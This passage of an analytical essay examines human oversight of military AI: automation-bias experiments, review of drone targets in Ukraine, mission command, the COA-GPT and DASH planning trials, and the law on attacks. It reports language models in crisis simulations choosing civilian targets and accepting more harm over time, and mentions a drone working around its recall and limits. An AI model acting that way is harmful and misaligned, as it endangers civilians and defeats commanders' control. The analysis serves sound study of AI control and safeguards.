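The last row probably overstates distrust of the AI. It suggests that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, but the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Somebody who was right and stayed right would then count as rejecting advice. The study reports 516 trials for the cadets, which is close to the total of about 524 that 236 people would produce by doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

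A harder task produced much more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave 135 people a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or an ally. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and participants then decided whether to fire a missile.

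When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time. Their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 54%, little better than tossing a coin. They deferred this often even though they could take as long as they liked to answer, but they couldn't check their identification because the symbol had gone. Those who changed their answer had also been less confident initially, averaging 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs.

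*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports a main experiment in which 316 people solved logic puzzles to choose medicines for imaginary aliens, some with a countdown and some without. With the countdown, people overrelied on AI more when its advice appeared before they had answered than when help was given in other ways, but this difference did not appear without the countdown. In a smaller experiment with 159 people, timers came on and off every five minutes, and people who had worked under pressure mostly kept the same habits after it ended. If crews behave similarly, an operator who learns to accept recommendations during an attack may go on accepting them afterwards.

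### How far these tasks resemble combat

The matched public got 52% of the practice rounds right, with no time limit and only two possible answers. Many of them were probably guessing, which gave them good reason to take advice. A trained radar operator is less likely to be guessing. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it reviewed and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four that found no bias used experts doing tasks that suited their work, and where similar studies did find bias, it was much weaker. Surveys may therefore exaggerate how readily professionals follow a machine.

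Other differences suggest that people would make more of these errors in real operations. The cadets typically finished the survey in 12 minutes, so nobody had to stay alert through an uneventful night. The advice was also wrong about half the time, whereas a system in service might be wrong once in a hundred recommendations. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The aircraft survey also could not detect errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the system raised no alarm.

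There is no sound way to convert the cadets' 3.9% into an error rate for a Patriot battery. The experiments are more useful for showing that people defer more to advice when they are unsure of their own answer, can't check the advice, or, under a deadline, see it before they have thought about the case.

### Overriding a system that is right

People also reject correct information, as the crew of USS Vincennes did when they believed a climbing airliner was attacking them. Similarly, Hawley warns that in a mass missile attack, operators who don't trust the automation may supervise it so closely that it can't engage quickly enough.

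Some organisations deal with this by telling people not to intervene. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the Navy instructs to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the right angle, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot still has to monitor the launch closely.

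A simple calculation shows when a reviewer does more good than harm. Let e be the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

c × e > f × (1 − e)

Suppose that the reviewer corrects half of the machine's errors.

| Machine's error rate | Highest rate of wrong overrides at which review still helps |
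|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 2% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% |

A reviewer who wrongly overturns 3% of a machine's correct recommendations can reduce total errors if the machine is wrong 10% of the time, but adds errors if it is wrong 2% of the time. Better software can therefore make a useful reviewer harmful, even if the reviewer performs as well as before.

This treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, which is a choice about payoffs. If a wrongly approved shot does ten times as much harm as a wrongly cancelled one, the limit for the 2% machine rises from 1% to about 10%. Wrongly cancelling a strike on a fixed building may delay it by an hour, while wrongly cancelling an interceptor may lead to the loss of a ship, so the same person can be worth having as a supervisor for the strike but not for the interceptor.

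### Volume, losses and jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine, people supervise automated systems under conditions that no survey reproduces. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief reports that Avengers, a Ukrainian platform that analyses drone and camera video, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate the targets and decide which are worth scarce munitions. One brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, and front-line units have about 50 to 60% of their authorised strength.

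The article argues that exhausted analysts may approve recommendations they can't properly assess. This is plausible, but the article gives no review times or error rates for Ukraine. It says this has already happened in Gaza, though reports of very short reviews there are unconfirmed.

Spending five minutes on each of 12,000 targets a week would take 1,000 hours, which 25 people could cover by working 40 hours each. But targets don't arrive evenly, so some have to wait. In a standard queueing model, with random arrivals and a single reviewer who takes five minutes on average, a target waits about 5 minutes if the reviewer is busy half the time and about 45 minutes if the reviewer is busy 90% of the time. If a unit loses half its reviewers, those who were busy half the time become busy all the time, and the queue keeps growing. A vehicle may well have moved by the time somebody looks at it,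 so reviewers have a strong reason to shorten each check even without orders to do so.

Jamming affects the last of the five steps. A person on the loop can stop a drone only while the link works. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukrainian forces use autonomy to navigate through jamming and to guide weapons in the final approach. Once the link is lost, the only supervision left is what the operator has already decided, such as the target and the area. Engineers could make the drone abandon its attack when it loses contact, but the enemy could then defeat any such drone by jamming it. Somebody has to choose before launch what the drone will do without contact.

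Ukraine has gone further with Octopus, an interceptor drone intended to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The article argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could cause more deaths than it prevents. This argument is fairly strong, because a missed drone may kill people while a mistaken interception usually destroys only a machine. It would be weaker where crewed aircraft are also flying.

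### Remedies for weak review

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend better training, design and procedures, based on accidents with Tesla's Autopilot, airliners and air-defence systems. Accidents can suggest a remedy, but showing how well it works takes an experiment or a careful trial. The evidence for individual remedies is uneven.

Making people give their own answer before they see the machine's has the best experimental support. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work in which this reduced overreliance. But it takes time, and experts who have already put effort into an answer may then ignore good advice. It also isn't sufficient, since participants in Holbrook's drone mission answered first and still deferred to the machine most of the time. Requiring a written reason for each approval has a similar purpose, but none of these experiments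 tested it, and people under pressure might paste in the same sentence each time.

Fewer alerts would leave more time for each one. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment on predicting reoffending in which people did better when they saw the algorithm's advice only in cases where it was more likely than they were to be right. But people also tend to rely more on advice they see less often. Swaroop's team found this effect among participants without a deadline, but it wasn't significant among those with one. Filtering alerts also risks omissions, because a reviewer can't question an alert the software has suppressed.

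The evidence on displaying uncertainty is indirect, because participants learned how well an adviser had been tested in general, not how likely a particular judgment was to be right. The cadets adjusted their trust in response to this information, but the matched members of the public did not. In the nine-country survey, it mattered mainly to people who already trusted AI more than average. A display that gives a 70% chance that a particular track is a missile might work better or worse, and it would mislead the crew if the estimate was wrong in combat conditions.

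Hawley wants training built around "tough cases" that stretch operators' understanding of the system, and planting errors in exercises is one way to provide them. This should counteract the complacency that comes from long runs of correct advice. If an exercise includes both wrong and correct recommendations, commanders can also measure how many errors a crew catches and how many correct recommendations it overturns. No controlled trial shows how much planting errors helps Patriot crews. The errors would have to keep changing, because even crews trained after 2003 made mistakes when a test went off script.

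A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers don't always make the same mistakes. If each independently misses 20% of wrong targets, both miss 4%. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared cause, such as the same outdated record, both miss about 11%. Commanders added a second look to Patriot after it shot down the Tornado, but this did not prevent the next shootdown. In the nine-country survey, people readily changed their answers in response to a human analyst they believed to be well trained, which suggests that the second reviewer should reach a conclusion before hearing the first one's.

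### When review improves the outcome

A reviewer is most useful when they can get information the machine lacks and have time to act on it. Checking a fixed building may take an hour with recent satellite images and a public map. Checking a single suspicious track over friendly territory may take 30 seconds on the radio with an air controller who knows which aircraft are due back. If the reviewer's only source is the system that produced the recommendation, more time may not help much.

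The harm from waiting also has to be acceptable, and somebody has to decide what happens if the reviewer doesn't answer. Holding fire is a sensible default for the building. With the same default, a system facing a ballistic missile headed for a city would not fire at it if the operator were distracted. The crew should also have shown, in exercises with the machine it will use, that its interventions prevent more harm than they cause.

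Where these conditions don't hold, an approval step can do harm by making people believe somebody is checking. The Cipher Brief proposes that planners state, for each type of mission, whether a person is in, on or out of the loop, why, and what they are giving up in speed, survivability and escalation risk. For a ship with 14 seconds to respond, planners who answered honestly might keep the button that stops a launch but put most of the crew's effort into the hours beforehand, when the crew can still check the air routes, test the IFF equipment and choose which doctrine statement to activate.

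## Giving machines a commander's intent and changing it during an operation

Armies often have to give orders to people who will soon be out of reach. A lieutenant sent to hold a crossroads may find an hour later that the enemy has gone another way, and new instructions may take another hour to arrive. Many armies therefore use mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to work out how. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice back about 150 years to the Prussian army. NATO now treats it as the whole alliance's command philosophy, although members apply it quite differently.

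The central part of such an order is the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose, method and desired end state. The order also sets limits, such as a line the unit may not cross, and reporting conditions, the events that should make the lieutenant call the commander. Under Australian doctrine, using initiative within those limits is a duty. Suppose the lieutenant's orders are to hold the crossroads so that a supply column can pass by six o'clock. If the column takes another road, the lieutenant can move the platoon to cover that road. With orders only to hold the crossroads, the platoon might spend the evening guarding a junction the column no longer needs.

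Intent therefore gives a subordinate a payoff to apply to cases the commander did not foresee, but it ranks only a few outcomes. The lieutenant's orders don't cover what to do if protecting the road would mean firing through a crowd of refugees, and the commander assumes any lieutenant would know.

### Why a written objective leaves gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's objective to a contract with a worker. A complete contract would state the worker's reward for every action in every situation, and in practice nobody can write one. Contracts omit the unforeseen and unlikely cases that Agrawal and colleagues mention, as well as situations that are hard to describe in terms a court could check. The parties also leave some gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell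 and Hadfield argue that engineers leave gaps in reward functions for much the same reasons, and that these gaps are routine and largely unavoidable.

They illustrate this with a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't include vases. A human worker paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention vases either. The worker knows that breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms.

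Soldiers fill the gaps in their orders in similar ways. Shared training gives the lieutenant and the commander the same idea of what an ordinary order leaves out. The lieutenant knows from shared norms that refugees matter, even when nobody has mentioned them. Accountability gives the lieutenant a reason to act on those norms, because a bad decision may lead to a court martial or the platoon's contempt. A drone given the same written order lacks training, norms and accountability unless somebody builds substitutes. Accountability is especially hard to replace because a drone has no career to lose.

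Adding "avoid vases" to the robot's reward function would not solve the problem. The robot should probably break the vase if the boxes contain medical supplies for dying patients, but perhaps not if those patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that writing a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They conjecture that a machine will instead need a way to consult human norms in situations its reward function doesn't cover, and they propose this as a subject for research.

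They also draw on work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who studied jobs in which only some of the tasks are easy to measure. Paying teachers according to test scores encourages them to neglect whatever the tests leave out, so a fixed salary may work better. The military equivalent would be a planning system that earns points for each target destroyed but none for keeping the local population cooperative, because nobody can measure cooperation quickly. Defining the objective of destroying targets more precisely could make the system's plans worse. A commander might do better to give the system fewer points per target, or to use it only for tasks in which the unmeasured goals matter little.

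### COA-GPT

Military planners call a possible plan a course of action, or COA. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe an assistant they built at the US Army Research Laboratory from GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. They gave it a mission, a description of the terrain, the position of every unit and extracts from military doctrine. It returned a plan with one command for each friendly unit. A person could then correct the plan in ordinary language.

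Goecks and Waytowich tested the system in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. A force of 16 units had to cross a river by several bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. Most of the enemy units defended fixed positions. Each version of the system produced five plans, which they ran ten times each. The best version scored 3.4% less on average than a human expert, but higher than earlier programs trained by reinforcement learning.

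However, COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the expert or the earlier programs did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because COA-GPT gave each unit one command at the start and couldn't revise it, while the others could change their commands throughout the battle.

People gave COA-GPT tactics as well as a goal. In the standard corrections, they told it to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation, and then to split most of the remaining force into two groups and attack the enemy artillery. The improvement after these corrections was therefore partly human work.

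The scoring shows how a programmed goal can differ from the commander's intent. The force gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat across a bridge. If all 16 units cross once, a plan that destroys all 17 enemy units and loses 8 friendly ones scores 250 points, the same as a plan that destroys 11 and loses 2. A commander with another battle to fight the next day would probably prefer the second plan, while one who had to clear the far bank that afternoon might need the first. The listed scoring also gives no points for seizing the objective, the stated purpose of the mission.

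COA-GPT produced a plan in seconds, or in a few minutes with corrections. The human expert controlled the units live with a mouse and keyboard instead of writing a plan, so the experiment does not measure the planning time saved.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has measured planning time in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), which began in 2025. The experiments use a model that divides command into 52 functions. According to DefenseScoop, 13 of these belong to battle management, and each represents a specific decision that a battle manager must make.

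*Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the first experiment dealt with a function called "perceive actionable entity", which determines whether an object of interest should become a target. The second dealt with "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon for a target. Developers watched crews working without machine help and then had two weeks to build tools for them. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War, 2025) reports that the final demonstrations compared crews working alone with crews using the software. In the third experiment, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain planned whole courses of action, for example to protect a disabled ship or to reroute aircraft whose base had been damaged.

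| Experiment | Speed | Usable plans |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Software sped up decisions about sevenfold | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2 | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in about 16 minutes for people | Accuracy "on par" with people, though some machine plans would not have worked |
| DASH 3 | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |

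The speed figures for the first two experiments come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), and those for the third come from the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The Air Force also judged which DASH 3 plans were usable. These accounts do not explain how the Air Force defined a usable plan, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Because the Air Force is developing these tools, outside judges who did not know which plans came from software would be useful.

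Estimates of the speed-up in DASH 2 vary widely. The numbers in the table imply a factor of about 400. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* compares 10 seconds with 16 minutes for a single plan, a factor of about 100. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes an early figure of 16. The software was faster by all of these measures, but they differ too much for a planner to estimate how much time a real headquarters would save.

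Checking takes time too. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 30 seconds each, checking 6,000 solutions would take one person 50 hours. The errors were also subtle. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, gave the example of a plan that used infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Noticing that requires knowing the weapons well, so he expected to need a person in the loop for the foreseeable future.

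The 97% in DASH 3 is the score of only the best of several tools, and the people it was compared with worked under difficult conditions. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately put the human planners under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One planner was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The planners also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. A team of experienced specialists using familiar equipment might have done much better than 48%.

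Making one step much faster may shorten the whole process only slightly. Generating courses of action is one of the 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. If the other 12 took ten minutes each, cutting this one from 19 minutes to one would reduce the total from 139 minutes to 121. Some steps also depend on other people's authority. Edwards (2026), in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*, notes that air battle managers can't order space or cyber operations. Even if software writes a plan quickly, a plan that includes a cyber attack has to wait for someone who can order it.

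### Faster search under goals people had set

The people and the software in DASH 3 started with the same briefing of about 20 pages. It contained the commander's intent and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, including their chances of defeating particular targets. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, said that people became overwhelmed and forgot or misremembered some of this information, while the best tools kept all of it. In DASH 2, according to Collins, the two most productive tools ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent.

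The speed therefore came from memory and from searching quickly through combinations of aircraft, weapons and routes. The software did not have to decide what the operation was for or how much risk was acceptable. The 97% doesn't show that the tool had better judgment than the operators, because a usable plan is one that would work, and that is mostly a matter of prediction. The result still matters, because a staff officer who no longer has to look up fuel loads has more time to ask whether the ship is worth the risk to the aircraft.

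Some judgment may also have gone into the software before timing began. The company with the best tool had already reformatted all the data and "translated all the narratives" in the briefing. If those narratives included the commander's intent, the company's engineers had to choose what phrases such as "minimise risk to the force" meant in numbers. The minute in the table doesn't include their work. In an actual operation, somebody would have to repeat at least part of it whenever the commander changed the intent.

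A more recent DASH experiment included scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed while the crew was working, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. The article gives no performance figures. Ohlund reported that decisions sped up significantly in MASH, a combined experiment held in May 2026, but analysis of the data was still under way, according to Host (2026) in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*.

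### Language models and unwritten limits

Language models may be able to fill some of the gaps that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield identified in 2018. They have learned from enormous amounts of human writing, including writing about what people consider wrong. A robot controlled by one might well walk around the vase without being specifically told to. A similar model, asked to plan an attack, might avoid targeting a hospital that the commander had forgotten to put on a no-strike list.

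Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested how far this extends to the choice of targets. He ran 90 simulations of international crises in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 making decisions over many turns. He measured how often the models chose civilian targets, and assigned each possible strike a simulated number of civilian casualties.

All three models attacked civilian objects, which violates the legal principle that attackers must distinguish these from military targets. Their violation rates ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and its strikes had an average simulated casualty value of 28.4. Gemini-2.5 chose an average of 0.90 such strikes, with an average value of 17.6. A commander who replaced one model with the other would therefore change the limits of the operation,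 even if the order stayed the same.

The models also accepted more harm as the crises continued. The average casualty value rose by about two-thirds, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Human commanders might also accept more casualties in a worsening crisis, so the increase isn't necessarily a malfunction. But it is a good reason to test such a system over long operations, because its early answers may be more restrained than its later ones.

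Drinkall tested three off-the-shelf models and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse. The results still show that a model may not apply a norm it has learned about from text. An army would have to repeat the test on the version it intends to use, with its own rules of engagement in the instructions.

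### Meaningful Human Command

Hepworth and colleagues want to extend mission command to machines. Many people in debates about autonomous weapons demand meaningful human control, which Hepworth and colleagues define as supervision by a person who understands what a system is doing and can intervene. They argue that constant supervision slows the machine down, gives the enemy a radio link to jam, and removes much of the reason for making the machine autonomous. They propose meaningful human command instead, in which a person states the intent and the limits, and the machine chooses how to act within a range of behaviour that people have tested and certified.

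A fictional story illustrates this. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy missiles prevent a helicopter from collecting him. His commander orders an uncrewed ground vehicle to take him to surgery. It offers three routes, and the commander picks one that is partly hidden by trees. The vehicle must put concealment before speed, report if its risk of detection rises above the normal limit, and notify the commander with a recommendation if changing route would add more than 5% to the journey.

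The vehicle first slows down to raise less dust. This adds 2–3% to the journey, so it only sends a short message. Then it reaches a fallen tree. The best way round would add 7%, so it asks for guidance, but the request doesn't get through and it takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the message partway through and approves the decision, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

The story describes delegation with limits well, but it is an easy test. Everything that goes wrong affects travel time or the risk of detection, which the commander had already considered. A harder test would have the vehicle pass a second wounded soldier who would die without help. If it stopped, the first soldier might die, and none of the limits covers that choice. The decision would be terrible for a human driver too, but the driver could draw on training and norms.

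The commander asked to hear about a long detour but didn't specify what the vehicle should do if it couldn't make contact, as happened when the message was lost. The vehicle used a built-in emergency mode, so the engineers had effectively chosen the default action. This worked well because a detour is easy to approve afterwards. If an armed drone exceeded its limits in the same way, approving the strike afterwards would not help anyone it had killed by mistake.

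Hepworth and colleagues answer the worry about accountability by pointing out that a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's use. They would hold people to account through the military unit as a whole. This may help establish who is to blame, but it doesn't fully replace the role of accountability in the vase example, where the worker avoids the vase partly because of the consequences of breaking it. A vehicle has no such concern, so the threat of punishment can influence its behavior only through its commander and designers, and only for problems they notice beforehand.

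Hepworth and colleagues also rate how well the principles of mission command apply to machines. In 2020 the defence analyst Robert Bunker had answered "yes and no" for shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative, and "no" for mutual trust. They change the first four to "yes", with some qualifications, and keep the "no". But they base the new ratings partly on their own story, which can't show how a real vehicle would behave. They acknowledge elsewhere that researchers have not yet measured, or even defined, a machine's understanding of its mission. In the story the vehicle repeats its orders back to the commander, which can expose a misunderstanding of the orders but not a disagreement about something they leave out.

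In 2023 the philosopher Kate Devitt proposed a narrower version of commander's intent, which she called "advance control directives". Hepworth and colleagues describe these as well-defined actions that a system may take in a range of scenarios. Devitt modelled them on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak. They resemble the doctrine statements on Aegis ships. Such a list gives a machine less freedom than intent does, but its gaps are easier to find because a reviewer can ask what happens in each scenario it omits.

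### Keeping delegated authority revisable

A commander who expects to learn more later can write an order that allows for changes, as the parties to a contract do when they plan to renegotiate. The simplest way is to limit the order by time and area. For example, it may allow a drone to attack only between two and three o'clock and only inside a marked box. These limits are easy to check because the drone needs only a clock and its position, although jamming can disrupt satellite navigation.

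Authority can also expire unless a person renews it. The longer it lasts, the more likely it is that something has made the order wrong. Suppose that orders become outdated at random, after an average time T, and that holding fire has a payoff of 0. If a strike under a valid order gains G and one under an outdated order does harm H, a strike is worthwhile on average only until:

Time since the last check = T × ln(1 + G/H)

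Here ln is the natural logarithm. With a gain of 10, this gives the following limits:

| Harm from a strike under an outdated order | T = 10 hours | T = 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 hour 49 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 200 | 29 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 1,000 | 6 minutes | about 1 minute |

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the drone always identifies its target correctly and that whoever renews the authority actually checks the situation. But it shows why one expiry time can't suit every weapon. A drone that intercepts other drones over empty fields can keep its authority for hours, while one that hunts vehicles near a town may need a new decision every few minutes.

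Conditions that return a decision to a person work like reporting conditions in an ordinary order. A commander might require the drone to send a request if other vehicles are close to the target, or if its classification of the target is uncertain. These conditions need not slow down clear cases, but the designers must know in advance which signs make a case doubtful, and someone must be available to answer the requests.

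A recall is an order to stop or come back. It lets a commander respond to events that nobody anticipated, but only if it arrives. If each of 40 drones independently has a 95% chance of receiving a recall, there is only about a 13% chance that all of them will. The commander therefore needs each drone to confirm receipt, and some other arrangement for those that don't reply.

When a drone loses communications, it follows a default setting, which may be to hold fire and circle, return to base, or continue under its last order. The best choice depends on the weapon and its target, so the commander should know the default before launch and be able to change it, rather than leave the choice to the manufacturer.

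A trained system might also learn to work around these devices, as the drone does in Hamilton's thought experiment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss research suggesting that a system designed to be uncertain about its true objective may assign value to human correction. A simpler precaution is to put the clock, the boundary and the recall in separate software that can block the weapon. Ryan Tseng, president of the drone company Shield AI, similarly recommends separating an aircraft's critical systems from its more complex AI.

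The controls also have to be hard to confuse. In 2003, an order to bring Patriot launchers to ready status also allowed them to fire. Pressing a button to renew a drone's authority shouldn't also widen its area or change the kinds of targets it can attack.

### A drone mission that changes after launch

Suppose a battalion launches an armed drone at 14:00 towards a valley 20 minutes away. The commander's intent is to stop rocket fire on a town until a convoy of evacuees has left by the eastern road. The drone is allowed to destroy rocket launchers within a defined area of the valley from 14:20 to 15:00.

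Enemy jamming cuts the radio link at 14:28. At 14:30 a bridge on the eastern road collapses, and the convoy turns into the valley. At 14:40 the drone's software mistakes one of the convoy's trucks for a rocket launcher. The link returns at 14:50. The table shows what each device would do by itself, and what it would do if the drone had found a real launcher standing alone.

| Device | Setting | The convoy's truck at 14:40 | A real launcher at 14:40 |
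|---|---|---|---|
| Written objective only | Destroy launchers | Attacks | Attacks |
| Time limit | 14:20 to 15:00 | Attacks, because the period is still open | Attacks |
| Area limit | The box in the valley | Attacks, because the convoy is inside it | Attacks |
| Expiring authority | Lasts 10 minutes; last renewed at 14:25 | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| Condition for asking a person | Three or more other vehicles within 200 metres; wait for an answer | Sends a request and holds fire | Attacks |
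| Recall | Sent at 14:31 | Attacks, because the recall has not arrived | Attacks, for the same reason |
| Lost-link default | Hold fire | Holds fire | Holds fire |

Only the condition for asking a person gives the right result in both cases. It works because the convoy happens to have a sign the drone can detect. If the truck had broken down and fallen behind, the drone would have attacked it. An enemy who knew the condition could also park a real launcher among other vehicles. Expiring authority and the lost-link default protect the truck wherever it is, but they let the launcher keep firing at the town for another ten minutes.

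The stated purpose would probably have been enough for a human pilot who recognised the convoy, since attacking the evacuees would defeat that purpose. It doesn't help a drone that has mistaken one of their trucks for a launcher. The time and area limits were reasonable at 14:00 but failed because the convoy moved into the area while the drone still had permission to attack. They would have protected the convoy if it had left the valley, or had arrived there after 15:00.

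At 14:50 the commander can both stop the drone and replace its order. The new intent is to protect the convoy in the valley, so the drone should search the hills above it. Planning software might produce a new search pattern in seconds, leaving the commander a few minutes to check the area and decide how close to the convoy the drone may fire. The commander also has to cancel the old order and get confirmation from the drone. If the drone only added the hills to its existing search area, it would still have permission to attack launchers in the valley, and it might again mistake the same truck for a launcher.

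## Whether law and ethics accept judgment exercised beforehand

Suppose the drone in the valley had attacked the convoy and killed several evacuees. Its commander had good reason to send it there at 14:00, but nobody could reach it at 14:40. Lawyers mostly agree on what somebody has to decide before an attack, but they disagree about how early a person may decide it, and so about whether the judgment at 14:00 would have been enough.

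### The law on attacks

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. Britain has ratified it, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. Governments still widely accept its basic rules on attacks as customary law, which binds every state.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians who take no direct part in the fighting. Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks, such as those with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target. The rule of proportionality, in the same article, bans an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

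Article 57, on precautions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians, and usually warn civilians the attack may affect. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

The words "expected" and "anticipated" support deciding in advance, because they make the test what a commander could reasonably foresee, and neither sets an earliest or latest time for the decision. The duty to cancel weighs against deciding in advance, because under it the first judgment is never final.

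| Duty | What people can settle before launch | What can make the answer out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Which objects count as military, and whether the weapon can recognise them in that area | Troops leave a building and families move in |
| Proportionality | How much expected civilian harm the target would justify | The target matters less, or more civilians arrive |
| Choice of weapon, method and warning | Almost everything | A safer weapon or a better moment becomes available |
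| Cancelling or suspending | Only the signs that should stop the attack | The duty lasts until nobody can stop the weapon |

Under the rule of distinction, a judgment that an object is a military target can hold for a whole war if the object is military by nature, such as an anti-ship missile. A house is a military target only while the enemy uses it for military purposes, so that judgment may hold for a day or a few minutes. Judgments about proportionality often expire sooner because they depend on both the target and the people near it. A commander cannot fulfill in advance the duty to cancel an attack, but can prepare for it by keeping a radio link or setting the conditions under which a drone aborts.

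Much depends on the word "feasible". When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that the word means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A crew with 14 seconds to respond therefore doesn't have to make a radio call that takes 30. But the people who planned the ship's voyage had days, so much more was feasible for them.

Article 57 also doesn't specify to whom a change must become apparent. The duty to cancel must still apply to a commander who chooses a weapon that reports nothing, despite what a literal reading would allow, because the same article requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout an operation. Artillery shells can't be recalled either, but they land within a minute or two at a point somebody chose, which leaves little time for the facts to change. The commander in the valley did send a recall at 14:31, but a court would probably be more interested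 in why someone who expected jamming authorized a drone to hunt on its own for 40 minutes.

### The permissive argument

The best-known case for accepting judgment exercised beforehand is "Out of the Loop" (2013), by Michael Schmitt, the law professor who commented on Israel's casualty limits, and Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer. They argue that the law does not require a person to weigh each strike at the moment it happens.

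A machine can estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, much as planners already do. It is worse at judging military advantage, which depends on how the battle is going, and Schmitt and Thurnher doubted that software would do this well any time soon. They would have a commander decide, before a bounded mission, the most civilian harm that a strike on each type of target may cause. The commander has to set this limit cautiously because the situation may change, and update it when that happens. People could also decide beforehand how much doubt about a target should stop the machine from attacking.

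This amounts to giving the machine a casualty limit, and how cautious the limit has to be depends on what the machine can't see. Suppose a commander regards more than one expected civilian death for every 10 points of military gain as excessive. The law contains no such ratio, but it makes the problem easier to follow:

| State of an enemy tank | Military gain | Most expected deaths the commander would accept |
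|---|---|---|
| Leading an assault | 40 | 4 |
| Parked in reserve | 10 | 1 |
| Broken down, with no crew | 2 | 0.2 |
| Crew surrendering | 0 | None; the attack is unlawful anyway |

A drone that can't tell these states apart needs a limit set for the least valuable state it is reasonably likely to encounter. If broken-down tanks are common, the limit is 0.2 even for a tank leading an assault. In practice, a cautious limit may come close to an order to attack only when nobody else is nearby. Such an order would satisfy proportionality if the drone could reliably detect people, but it would rule out many lawful strikes. It would not protect the crew that is trying to surrender, because attacking them would violate distinction, which a casualty limit doesn't address.

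### The restrictive argument

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which looks after the Geneva Conventions, starts from the fact that the rules bind people, not machines. Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must make qualitative assessments that depend on the circumstances at the time of the attack. A person who activates a weapon without knowing what it will strike, or where and when, has nothing specific to assess. Anews reports that the organisation is concerned that the effects of such weapons are hard to predict and limit, and that the UN human rights office doubts whether machines can make the complex assessments the law requires.

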